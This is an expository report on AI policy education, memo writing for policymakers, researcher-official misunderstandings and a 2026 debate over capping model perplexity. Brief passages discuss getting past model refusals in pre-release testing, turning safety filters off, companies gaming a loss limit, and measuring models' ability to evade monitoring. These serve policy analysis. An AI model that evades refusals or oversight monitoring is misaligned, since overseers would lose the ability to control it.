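The same researchers have since randomly assigned elite Pakistani officials to AI workshops (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen 2024, *AI Education as State Capacity*). The training made the officials more willing to adopt AI and changed how they allocated funds for digitisation. Some were also randomly exposed to what the researchers call "AI fairness activism", which reduced both their willingness to adopt AI and the funding for digitisation. Citizens rated the efforts of AI-trained officials more highly, particularly on land disputes, but the fairness material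 lowered those ratings.

*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), which appears to be the trial's registration, describes a plan for one workshop on the benefits of AI for policymaking, another on its dangers, and a control group with no training. Officials seem to have shifted in line with the material they were given. This shows that short AI training can affect budgets, but not that anyone understood AI better. An official who wants more AI after a talk on its benefits may have learned a great deal or may just have believed the speaker.

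### Confidence is easier to raise than knowledge

Recent British trials show why organisers should measure more than satisfaction. The Cabinet Office's *Summary Report of the Digital Excellence Programme Pilot Randomised Control Trial* covers online training for senior civil servants and those moving towards senior roles, including a module on "AI confidence". At the end, trained participants scored 51.6 on the AI questions, against 48.2 in the control group. Participants were describing their own attitudes and behaviour, so the questions didn't test knowledge. The trial found no difference in self-reported productivity.

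The trial was also small. Of the 158 people who signed up, 43 didn't answer the final survey, which left 47 in the trained group and 68 in the control group. If the two groups started out equal, about 32 people dropped out of the trained group and 11 out of the control group. Those who stayed in the trained group were probably more interested in the training, which would make it look more effective than it was. Participants also asked for a newer AI module, since the one they took dated from 2023.

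The Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Academy* (2025) did test knowledge, though its course trained government analysts to teach colleagues about programme evaluation, not AI. In a randomised trial, the analysts' confidence in teaching rose by about one point out of five, and they gained an average of eight contacts across government. They also scored higher on the knowledge questions, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because they already knew a lot. Measuring only confidence would have made the course look more successful.

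Most AI courses for officials report even less. A course that Peter Wallich and a colleague developed at the UK AI Security Institute has reached more than 400 civil servants, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, which gives no results. In South Africa, a university laboratory trained more than 200 members of parliament in 2026. Stellenbosch University's *SU Policy Innovation Lab helps equip Parliament for AI* (2026) cites the deputy speaker's mention of the training in a speech as a sign of its influence. Her mention suggests she valued the training, but it would be better evidence of influence if members asked ministers harder questions about government AI systems.

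Before planning its training, Zambia's parliament surveyed all members and staff and found uneven knowledge and significant gaps on AI governance, according to the IPU, an international organisation of parliaments. Other organisers could do the same. Repeating the survey six months after a course, with a few factual questions in it, would cost little. A parliament with more applicants than places could also choose participants by lottery and use those who missed out as a comparison group.

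### Do demonstrations alarm people more than they inform them?

Hearing a fake recording of your own voice is memorable, but it teaches you little about how often such fakes succeed. Experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026) suggest that vivid material can affect feelings and opinions quite differently. Participants saw a personalised AI-generated scenario about a policy risk, an ordinary written scenario or a placebo. In a study on science funding, the personalised version made the issue feel much closer, and participants rated the issue's effects on them at 7.55 on a scale from 1 to 9, against 5.73 for the placebo. Yet their attitudes differed from the placebo group's by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. In a second study, on satellites, the effect on attitudes was large, at about 0.67 standard deviations.

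Neither study was about AI risks or lawmakers, but together they suggest it is hard to predict what a frightening demonstration will do. It may worry people without changing their view of any policy, or change their view a lot while giving them very little information.

CivAI's founders would reply that demonstrations correct officials' outdated picture of AI. Hiregowdara and Hansen don't pitch particular policies, but Hiregowdara hopes lawmakers will base their decisions on "the actual present state of the technology". This is a good answer if the audience has underestimated what AI can do. Someone who thinks cloning a voice takes a film studio is better informed after hearing a clone made with public tools, even if they are also more frightened.

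The director of the Center for AI Policy said openly that its exhibition should help motivate Congress to pass legislation. The demonstrations could still be accurate, but an organisation that wants a law has little reason to show failed attempts. A fairer format would show ten attempts instead of the best one, run the same task without AI, and explain which defences already work. This format would be duller, so fewer members of Congress might attend.

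### Who is doing the teaching?

Stanford's main dinner in 2026 had three speakers besides the moderator. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies need. Fei-Fei Li, HAI's founding director, runs the AI company World Labs. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, sits on the board of C3.ai. On other days, staffers heard from Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, and learned about chips from a professor who advises the chipmaker TSMC. Congress's decisions on exports, energy and regulation could affect all these companies.

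Wald told VentureBeat that Stanford differs from Microsoft or Google because it is an academic institution and doesn't have products to sell. That difference is real, but some professors have their own companies, and the university has a financial interest too. HAI told staffers in its welcome letter that American leadership in AI requires sustained investment in academic research, which may well be true, but Stanford would receive some of that money.

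Excluding everyone with ties to a company would make the course worse, since so many of the experts work in industry. The programme listed the speakers' affiliations, and staffers also heard from people outside the companies, including Deborah Raji, the critic of Open Philanthropy's network of fellows. But Raji spoke on a three-person panel on the first afternoon, while Huang spoke at the dinner. Staffers would have learned more about the disagreements if a critic of the chip industry had joined Huang at the dinner.

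### What the teachers learn

In its letter, HAI also asked staffers to share their experience of making AI policy. The agenda allowed time for questions but had no session where a staffer taught the researchers, so anything the professors learned came from questions and conversations over meals.

Teachers can also learn a lot from participants. Hopsø and Svanæs learned from interviews that people expected one AI system to be good at everything, and from the pilot that their examples should be closer to participants' lives. The participant who talked about his own side's view of bias also warned them that a lecture treating bias as an established problem may lose some of the audience's attention, while an exercise lets people see bias for themselves. British civil servants wanted more help applying the ideas to their work, especially on data security and ethics.

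Organisers seldom publish the questions that participants ask. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) calls for research into where policymakers feel least prepared, and publishing an anonymous list of questions would be an easy first step. For example, a researcher might prepare an hour on how chips work, and four staffers might ask how a regulator would find out that a company had trained a model above a legal threshold. The researcher would learn that the staffers needed a different lecture, and might also have found a research project.

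## What do machine learning researchers learn about writing for policymakers?

Staff who miss a class or meeting may have only a written summary to rely on. Machine learning researchers are used to writing papers that explain what they found, but a policy memo helps a particular reader decide what to do. Most advice on memos comes from people who have written or read them in government, and few have tested whether it works.

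### The decision comes first

In AAAS's *The STPF Application*, a policy fellow tells scientists applying for government fellowships to open a memo with its main recommendation, followed by brief background, the evidence and what to do next. That advice replaces the usual order of a research paper, which goes from earlier work through methods and results to a conclusion. The fellow imagines a staffer reading the memo on a crowded Metro train and getting through only two or three lines.

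MIT Communication Lab's *Policy Memo*, a guide written with Dan Pomeroy of MIT's International Policy Lab, recommends much the same order. It also suggests headings that state a finding, so that someone who reads only the headings still gets the argument. To show how much presentation matters, it describes the growth of renewable electricity in New England in four ways, as a paragraph full of numbers, a table, a chart and a short takeaway. The paragraph shows that generation rose every year from 2011 to 2015, but only the takeaway states that growth was slowing, from about 10% a year to 4%, which could well matter more to someone setting a target.

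Nick Sinai, a former US deputy chief technology officer, says in Harvard Kennedy School's *Interview Nick Sinai, HKS Adjunct Lecturer* that memo writers should make clear whether they are asking for a decision, briefing the reader or proposing something new. He wants memos to be "painfully short". Mike Firestone, policy chief to the mayor of Boston, prefers about two pages on the decision needed, why it is needed now and what happens next, according to the school's *Insight from Mike Firestone*. He likes writers to attach the supporting reports, but not to send them instead of a memo.

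If there are several options, the memo should compare them. The MIT Communication Lab asks for the pros and cons of each, and advice from Syracuse University stresses who would gain and lose. Researchers may find this unfamiliar, since they can end a paper by calling for more research without saying who would pay for it or what should happen in the meantime.

### Who has the power to act?

A recommendation is useless if its reader has no legal power to carry it out. Booth gives an example from finance in *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* (2025). Five of the seven US financial regulators can examine and regulate the technology companies that supply banks, but the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees mortgages, can't. A researcher who wants that agency to inspect an AI supplier should therefore write to Congress and ask for a law that gives the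 agency the power.

Researchers also propose rules that already exist. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 never mentions AI, but it requires a lender that refuses a loan to explain why, even if software made the decision. Booth thinks this effectively rules out deep learning for such decisions, but that depends on how well anyone can explain what a model did. Whether or not Booth is right, a memo on AI lending should start from the 1974 law.

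Naming the exact legal power an agency would use has become more important since the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in 2024. Under that doctrine, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. An agency that stretches an old law to cover AI is now more likely to lose in court.

### A brief, a comment and a bill

Researchers who want to influence US policy mostly write three kinds of document:

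| Document | Who reads it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| One-page brief | A staffer, then perhaps the member or official | Before the meeting or vote it concerns |
| Comment on a proposed rule | Agency staff writing the final rule | The closing date in the official notice |
| Suggested legislative text | A staffer, then the legislature's own lawyers | Before the committee amends the bill |

The AAAS applicants had a week to write their one-page memo, but the fellow says people working in policy sometimes get 30 minutes. Wagstaff recommends delivering a brief in person, and an experiment by the political scientist Adam Zelizer gives this some support. He told the Niskanen Center that he met about 75 legislators in a southern US state to brief them on real bills, and that the briefings made them more likely to cosponsor those bills. But he was working for a group of legislators, so an unknown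 researcher might have less success.

A comment on a proposed rule can be much longer. *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, a guide on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's website, advises people to cite the page, column and paragraph they object to, suggest an alternative and admit its trade-offs. It stresses that commenting is not a vote and that one well-supported comment can outweigh a thousand form letters. MIT Communication Lab's *Public Comment on Pending Regulation* adds that agencies must respond to the issues people raise before issuing a final rule. It suggests repeating the recommendations at the end, because some regulators skip straight to the conclusion.

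Agencies and the White House also publish requests for information, usually at an earlier stage, but have no such duty to respond to the comments they receive. Wagstaff counts more than 10,000 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan but only 350 on its AI research and development plan. A machine learning researcher probably has a better chance of standing out among the 350.

Oleszek (2014) explains in *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* that anyone can suggest wording for a bill, but only a member can introduce one in the House. The House's own drafting lawyers don't work directly for the public, so a researcher's wording has to reach them through a member's office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*, these lawyers give priority to bills about to go to a markup, a floor vote or negotiations with the Senate.

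Because the lawyers will probably rewrite the text anyway, the researcher can contribute most by settling what it should do. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Quick Guide to Legislative Drafting* (2012) lists six questions. For a bill that requires developers to test powerful AI models, they would be:

- What harm is the bill meant to prevent?
- Which models does it cover?
- Which agency will run the scheme?
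- What happens to a developer that doesn't test?
- When does the duty begin?
- Which existing laws does it change?

Small words can also change what a law requires. The office's *Intro to Drafting* (2026) has sections on "shall" and "may", and on "means" and "includes". An agency that "shall" publish test results has to do so, while one that "may" publish them can choose. If a covered model "means" one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, models trained with less compute are exempt. If the term "includes" models above that threshold, a court might decide that it covers others.

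### Learning from a coach

A coach can point out which sentence in a researcher's draft will confuse its reader, which a written guide can't do. The Federation of American Scientists coaches people through a policy memo for a few hours a week over 4 to 12 weeks, according to its *Turning big ideas into real-world impact*. Applicants have to name the person who could act on their idea and the steps that person would take. One participant said the coaching had also changed how they applied for research grants and discussed policy in their papers, though, as with other schemes, the organisers chose which comments to publish.

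The Federation of American Scientists also runs a part-time fellowship, which in the first half of 2025 covered only AI safety and gave fellows mentors while they wrote their memos. The next AI safety cohort attracted 3,700 applicants, according to the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Many people want to learn to write for policymakers, but coaching takes too much staff time to reach most of them.

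### One result, written twice

Suppose a state agency plans to let an AI assistant answer questions from people claiming unemployment benefits. A machine learning researcher evaluates the assistant and writes this abstract, in which all the numbers are invented.

> We compared a commercial AI assistant with agency staff on 800 questions sampled at random from last year's enquiries, assigning 400 at random to each. Two caseworkers marked every answer without knowing its source. The assistant answered 12.0% of questions incorrectly (48/400) and staff 8.0% (32/400). The difference of 4.0 percentage points (95% CI −0.1 to 8.1) was not statistically significant. All questions were in English, and the results may not apply to other languages or later versions of the assistant.

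"CI" stands for confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. The researcher calculates the standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample: √(0.12 × 0.88/400 + 0.08 × 0.92/400) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 4.0. It just includes zero, so the assistant might be no worse than the staff.

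With help from a mentor who used to work at the agency, the researcher turns the abstract into a memo:

> **To:** Director, state benefits agency
>
> **Decision needed by 1 December: whether to postpone the AI assistant**
>
> We recommend moving the launch from 1 January to 1 March and testing the assistant on more questions first.
>
> **The assistant may give more wrong answers than staff do.** In our test, it got 12 in 100 questions wrong and staff got 8. At 200,000 questions a year, we estimate 8,000 extra wrong answers, but there could be almost none or as many as about 16,000. A wrong answer could cost a claimant a payment. We tested questions in English only.
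>
> **You have three options.**
>
> - Launch on 1 January. This saves $100,000 a month, with the risk above.
> - Postpone to 1 March. This costs $240,000: $200,000 in delayed savings and $40,000 for more testing. The new test would measure the gap to within about 1.5 in 100 either way.
> - Cancel. Claimants keep the service they have, and the agency gives up $1.2 million a year in savings.
>
> **The contract lets you postpone once**, for up to two months, with 30 days' notice.
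>
> We prefer to postpone because claimants would not rely on the assistant until we knew more. If you would accept 8 more wrong answers in every 100 in return for the savings, you could launch in January.

The mentor first asked what the director had to decide and by when, which the abstract doesn't mention. The mentor also knew about the contract, the savings and the number of enquiries. The researcher worked out that testing would cost $40,000. Two caseworkers would both spend five minutes on each of 6,000 new answers, which comes to 1,000 hours at $40 an hour.

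The mentor cut "not statistically significant" because the director might take it to mean that the assistant was as good as the staff. The range of wrong answers a year expresses the uncertainty better, because the director can weigh it against the savings. The mentor moved details of the sampling and marking to an attachment, but kept the point about English because it would matter a great deal if many claimants write in Spanish.

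The memo's last sentence leaves the director to decide how many wrong answers are worth $100,000 a month, much as James Fisk tried at Geneva to leave the choice of threshold to Washington.

### Edits to refuse

A mentor may also suggest wording that is clearer or more striking but no longer true. The researcher should refuse it and offer something else:

| Suggested wording | What is wrong with it | What the researcher could write |
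|---|---|---|
| "The assistant is as accurate as staff." | The gap could be as large as 8 in 100. | "The test was too small to tell whether the assistant is less accurate." |
| "The assistant is 50% less accurate." | It made 50% more mistakes in the test, but its accuracy was 88% against 92%. | "It got 12 in 100 wrong, and staff got 8 in 100 wrong." |
| "It will give 16,000 more wrong answers a year." | This presents the top of the range as a forecast. | "Our best estimate is 8,000, but it could be almost none or about 16,000." |
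| "Thousands of people will lose benefits." | The test counted wrong answers, not lost payments. | "A wrong answer could cost a claimant a payment." |
| "AI chatbots are less reliable than people." | The researcher tested one version of one product at one agency, and even there the result was uncertain. | "This assistant may be less reliable than this agency's staff." |

A mentor who wants firmer wording has a point. *Salience, Scientific Uncertainty, and the Agenda-Setting Power* (2021) examines genetically modified food labelling, vaccination against human papillomavirus and indoor tanning. Lawmakers introduced fewer bills when the media reported more scientific uncertainty. This is a correlation, and waiting may have been sensible in some of those cases, but it suggests that admitting uncertainty can make action less likely. The memo therefore recommends something the director can do while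 the uncertainty remains. Removing the range would make the recommendation sound stronger but would also remove the reason for more testing.

### Do stories work better than expert information?

Sinai says strong policy writers tell a story. The best test of this advice in AI policy is Schiff and Schiff's email experiment with US state legislative offices. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that emails with stories got 34% more engagement, and emails with expert information 28% more, than emails that only gave background on the sender. The experiment measured engagement by clicks and webinar sign-ups, not by votes or bills.

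The percentages may also make the effect sound larger than it was. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* describes a trial in which researchers emailed 6,509 state legislators about childhood trauma. About 3% clicked a link, whichever version of the email they got. If the AI emails had a similar baseline click rate, a 34% increase would mean about one more click for every 100 emails.

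Schiff and Schiff also found that offices in states without AI laws were more likely to engage. This is encouraging for researchers who want to help before anyone has drafted a bill, although many more states have passed AI laws since then.

Research on other subjects doesn't clearly favour stories. One study in *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* found that staffers preferred briefs built around a story, while legislators were more likely to use statistical ones. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, tested messages about public investment in childcare on state legislators and found that stories could reduce their support for it. Counting clicks wouldn't have revealed this effect, because a legislator can read a story with interest and come away less convinced.

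### Does telling a story make a researcher less neutral?

One vivid story can be mistaken for evidence of how often something happens. Robert Williams's wrongful arrest shows that facial recognition can contribute to a serious injustice, but not how often the software makes mistakes or whether witnesses make more. A researcher who picks the case because it supports a ban, and leaves out the error rates, is campaigning for the ban.

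But avoiding stories doesn't make a researcher neutral, because the researcher still chooses which statistics to report. From the New England figures, a supporter of renewable energy could accurately write that generation grew by a third in four years, and a critic could just as accurately write that growth had slowed by more than half.

Linnington, a retired US Army colonel who teaches policy writing, gives a more useful rule in Harvard Kennedy School's *Insight from Abigail Linnington*: separate facts and objective analysis from judgements and recommendations. Syracuse University advises writers to give policymakers the facts they need to reach their own conclusions, and to limit the writer's opinions mostly to whether a policy would achieve its goal, rather than whether the goal is good. A story can meet both standards if it is true and reasonably typical, and if the researcher states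 in the memo how common such cases are. Expert information did about as well as stories in the AI experiment, so a researcher who is still uncomfortable with stories probably loses little by leaving them out.

In the benefits example, the mentor might ask for a story about a claimant who missed a rent payment because of the assistant. No such person exists, because the assistant hasn't launched and the test used old questions. The researcher could instead describe one of the assistant's wrong answers and what might have happened to someone who followed it. But the staff also got 32 questions wrong, and one of those mistakes would make an equally sad story in favour of launching. Any example in the memo, from either side, should appear next to both error rates.

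## Where do technical researchers and policymakers misunderstand each other?

The mentor in the benefits example cut "not statistically significant" because the director might have read it as "no difference". Similar mistakes happen in real AI policy, and five of them recur. Competent, honest people can make them. The evidence for each is mostly one or two cases, which show how the mistake happens but not how often.

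### One word, two meanings

Regulating AI requires defining it, and researchers and policymakers define it differently. For *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) surveyed AI researchers and reviewed published policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions that describe what a system does technically, while the policy documents tended to define AI by comparing machines with human thinking or behaviour.

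Suppose a welfare agency uses software to flag claims that might be fraudulent. Most researchers would call it AI if it learned from past claims. An official who defines AI by comparing it to humans might not, because nothing about the software seems human. Krafft and colleagues worried that this difference in definitions would lead regulators to focus on hypothetical future machines rather than software already in use. Chatbots have since made the comparison to humans less hypothetical, but it still fits the fraud software poorly.

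Legal definitions of AI have moved closer to the researchers'. A 2018 US defence law included systems "designed to think or act like a human". The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 instead covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act listed techniques, including statistical methods so common that critics thought it would cover ordinary software. The final Act dropped the list, and one of its criteria is whether a system infers from its input how to produce its output. The string and pins in the Norwegian workshop arguably meet that criterion. In 2025 the Commission published guidance that excluded some simple statistical predictions.

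"Safety" is just as ambiguous. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, announces OpenAI's support for four California bills that he says strengthen the "AI safety ecosystem". One protects children who use companion chatbots, another requires companies that synthesise genes to screen their orders, and two concern the people who audit and assess AI. A staffer who works on "AI safety" may have the chatbot bill in mind, while a technical researcher may mean preventing a model from evading human control, and they could talk for some time before noticing the difference.

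Companies often call a model "open" if anyone can download its weights. Many software engineers expect "open source" to also include the training code and the freedom to use the model for any purpose. Meta described its Llama models as open source, although the licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The distinction matters legally because the EU AI Act exempts some open-source models from some of its documentation requirements.

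A pair can find these differences quickly if both people sort the same ten products into "covered" and "not covered", then discuss the ones they sorted differently. Nobody appears to have tested this on people drafting AI laws. But it takes perhaps half an hour, and a disagreement about the fraud software is much easier to resolve before a bill passes than in court.

### When a test finds nothing

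Before Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, tested it. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, an online forum post, argues that the institute probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Anthropic also seems not to have shared its techniques for getting past the model's refusals. The post says the test was better than nothing but warns that users with more time and newer methods might find dangerous abilities that the testers missed.

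If a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, the tester can't easily tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has learned to withhold it. A minister who hears that government experts found nothing alarming may assume they ruled out the second possibility. The post shows how this mistake could happen but doesn't identify anyone who made it.

Even a tester with full access can make only a limited number of attempts. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 300 tries. If its true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. Over a million similar requests, that could mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* tries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/*n*. These estimates assume that the test requests resemble real ones, and a determined attacker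 will probably try harder than the testers did.

The remedy is to give testers deeper access and to report what they could not check. According to the same post, Google DeepMind let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The House briefing on altered models gives some support for deeper access, because a model without safeguards complied with a request that another model refused. The researcher can then report a result that an official will find much harder to shorten to "safe": "We made 300 attempts over two weeks with the filters off and found no dangerous answers, but the true rate could be as high as 1%."

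### How a research measure became a proposed speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed using a research measure to help limit AI capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that companies should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Eight days later, in the OpenAI post *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post suggested perplexity as the measure and called it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ".

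To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word that actually came next. Suppose the probabilities for three words are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

1. Multiply them, which gives 1/64.
2. Take the cube root, because there are three words, which gives 1/4.
3. Divide 1 by the result, which gives a perplexity of 4.

The model did as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words each time. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect one would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss, which is about 1.39, 0.69 and 0 for these three models.

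The difference between perplexity and its logarithm would matter in a law. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a perplexity score of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) makes clear that these figures are logarithms. Perplexity itself can't be lower than 1, so a law that banned models with a perplexity below 0.8 wouldn't apply to any model.

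Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that researchers measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that merges many tests:

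| OpenAI model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also objects that companies could cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. They would give up almost nothing by doing this, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, yet it would do terribly at predicting any word with a Z in it. If a model gives each of 100 words a probability of 1/2, its loss is 0.69.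 Lowering the probability of just one of those words to one in a million raises the loss to 0.82. By comparison, OpenAI's published loss fell by only about 0.2 between GPT-3.5 and its newest models, although its units may differ.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

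Loss was informative partly because nobody had a reason to make it look bad, and a legal limit on it would give every company near the limit a reason to do so. Turning a research measure into a rule generally carries this risk, and legislators would face it with almost any single number, including the compute thresholds already in some laws.

Pachocki anticipated part of this. He proposed limits that used "perplexity and other measurements", and the problems he listed included progress outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies. OpenAI's test text came from its own code, and Anthropic measures loss on different data, so the two companies' figures can't be compared directly.

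A cap might still slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best downloadable models (range 35% to 75%). If the same pattern held elsewhere, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure the pattern would hold, especially once companies had put all their effort into the stages the cap didn't cover. Larsen and colleagues think a cap would be good but weaker than other proposals.

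Kaplan's remedy is to track loss, the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, all together. He also wants outside auditors inside the companies. Cheating would be harder because a company would have to disguise several results at once, but no one has yet tried this approach as a limit. Until someone does, a policy practitioner can help by asking the researcher how they would get round the rule if their employer told them to.

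### Advice about last year's models

OpenAI's loss figures also show how quickly technical advice can go out of date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If an official had asked in January 2026 how long the loss would take to fall by another 0.1, a careful researcher with all the data would have said about four and a half years. At the new rate, it would take less than eight months. Part of the change may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, attributes this concern to the philosopher Toby Ord but doubts it.

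Progress on broader measures has sped up too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that from April 2024 the best score on its capability index rose almost twice as fast as it had over the previous two years.

The EU AI Act ran into this problem. The Commission's draft of April 2021 described the AI of its time reasonably well. It sorted AI systems mainly by what people used them for, and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the EU's institutions were still working on the text, and they added rules for such models before the law took effect in 2024.

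Advice can also be up to date but arrive too late to change a bill's wording. OpenAI endorsed the four California bills in September 2026, after the legislature had passed them, when its support could only affect whether the governor signed them. It had earlier declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane says it changed its mind because of a recent jump in capabilities.

The practitioner can help by sharing a calendar. The organisers of the congressional matching scheme asked each office what it needed soon, though the trial can't show how much that step contributed to the results. The researcher can date the advice, name the models it covers and describe what would make it wrong. If the researcher had said "This holds unless the loss starts falling more than twice as fast", the official would have known in January when to call back.

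### Where technical advice stops

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He knew as much as anyone about how software might learn to read scans. But the number of radiologists a country needs also depends on how many scans doctors order, who is liable for mistakes, and what else radiologists do. Five years later, hospitals were still hiring them. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis. A health ministry that had followed his advice would have cut training places and then had to wait years for new radiologists.

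For example, an official asks a researcher, "Will AI replace radiologists?" The researcher can answer only the part about images. Neither of them says where that part ends, so the official trusts the rest of the answer as much as the part about images.

Value judgements slip into technical questions in the same way. Altman and Brockman want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A researcher can estimate how often monitoring would miss a model's bad behaviour, but how many misses to accept is a policy choice. The post leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but according to Constantin, it doesn't say where the first limit should be or who would check it. Somebody will have to choose those numbers, and if only the companies' engineers understand the scale, they will probably do it, as the scientists at Geneva did with underground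 tests.

A researcher can avoid this by giving conditional answers, such as "If you can accept one miss in 1,000, this monitor is good enough; if you need one in 10,000, it isn't." Geneva offers some support for this approach, though it is only one case. At a later meeting, the American scientists insisted on recommending alternative systems instead of one. Some officials will still ask, "But what would you do?" The researcher can answer, as long as they make clear they are now speaking as a citizen.

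### Is it really a misunderstanding?

Some people would object that companies and officials often understand each other well but want different things, and that mentoring will not change that. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation, called an earlier set of OpenAI policy proposals a real improvement and liked the ideas on auditing and incident reporting. But he also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies friendly to the industry, and to the OpenAI executives behind it. Brockman, who co-wrote the November proposal for limits, has been a major donor to the committee.

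Calvin's objection doesn't depend on anyone misreading the proposals. If a company asks for audits in public and pays to defeat politicians who would require them, a clearer explanation of auditing won't help. Some questions can help a practitioner tell which kind of problem they have:

| Question | Points to a misunderstanding | Points to a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Can each side describe the other's position in words the other accepts? | No | Yes, and they still disagree |
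| Can each side name evidence that would change its mind? | Yes, and it moves when the evidence arrives | No, or it then asks for something else |
| Does the person say the same thing to lawmakers, customers and investors? | Yes | No |
| Does each side's view of the facts suit its employer? | Not consistently | Nearly always |

At Geneva every scientist's position matched his nationality, but Barth found no evidence of bad faith. Conflicts can also be about values, without involving money. Two independent researchers may agree on how often a monitor fails but disagree about whether that rate is acceptable.

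The argument over perplexity is clearly not a misunderstanding, since Kaplan built his case on OpenAI's figures and Pachocki had already listed one of the same weaknesses. Self-interest is harder to rule out, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete and either might prefer a limit that stops the other first. Outsiders can't tell which company a cap would stop first, because the two loss scales aren't comparable. However, both companies published data that helps their competitors, and Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks. These actions make pure self-interest a less likely explanation, but a legislator should still want the auditors.

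OpenAI's change of mind on the California bills is more ambiguous. Lehane names the evidence that moved the company, as one would expect if it had underestimated the risk. But endorsing a bill that has already passed is also an easy way to look cooperative, and he still argues for federal rules that would apply only to a few of the largest developers. Both explanations could be true. A better test will come when a similar bill is still in committee and OpenAI has to say which clauses it would accept.

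## How have hardware specialists and policy analysts worked together on compute governance?

Compute governance means rules and technical measures that act on AI through chips and data centres. Compute is easier to compare between companies than perplexity, because an arithmetic operation is the same in any data centre and somebody has to own the chips that perform it. The people who write the rules need to know which properties of a chip or a training run matter, and what a government can demand and check.

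Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons why governments can act on compute more easily than on data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A government can keep a chip from a buyer, whereas code is easy to copy. Officials can count chips and operations. A handful of companies dominate key steps in chip production.

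The paper has 19 authors, from OpenAI, university computer science departments, a law institute and a public policy school, among other places. They disagreed considerably about which of their proposed measures would be desirable. A note on the first page credits each of them with ideas or text, but doesn't record who taught whom.

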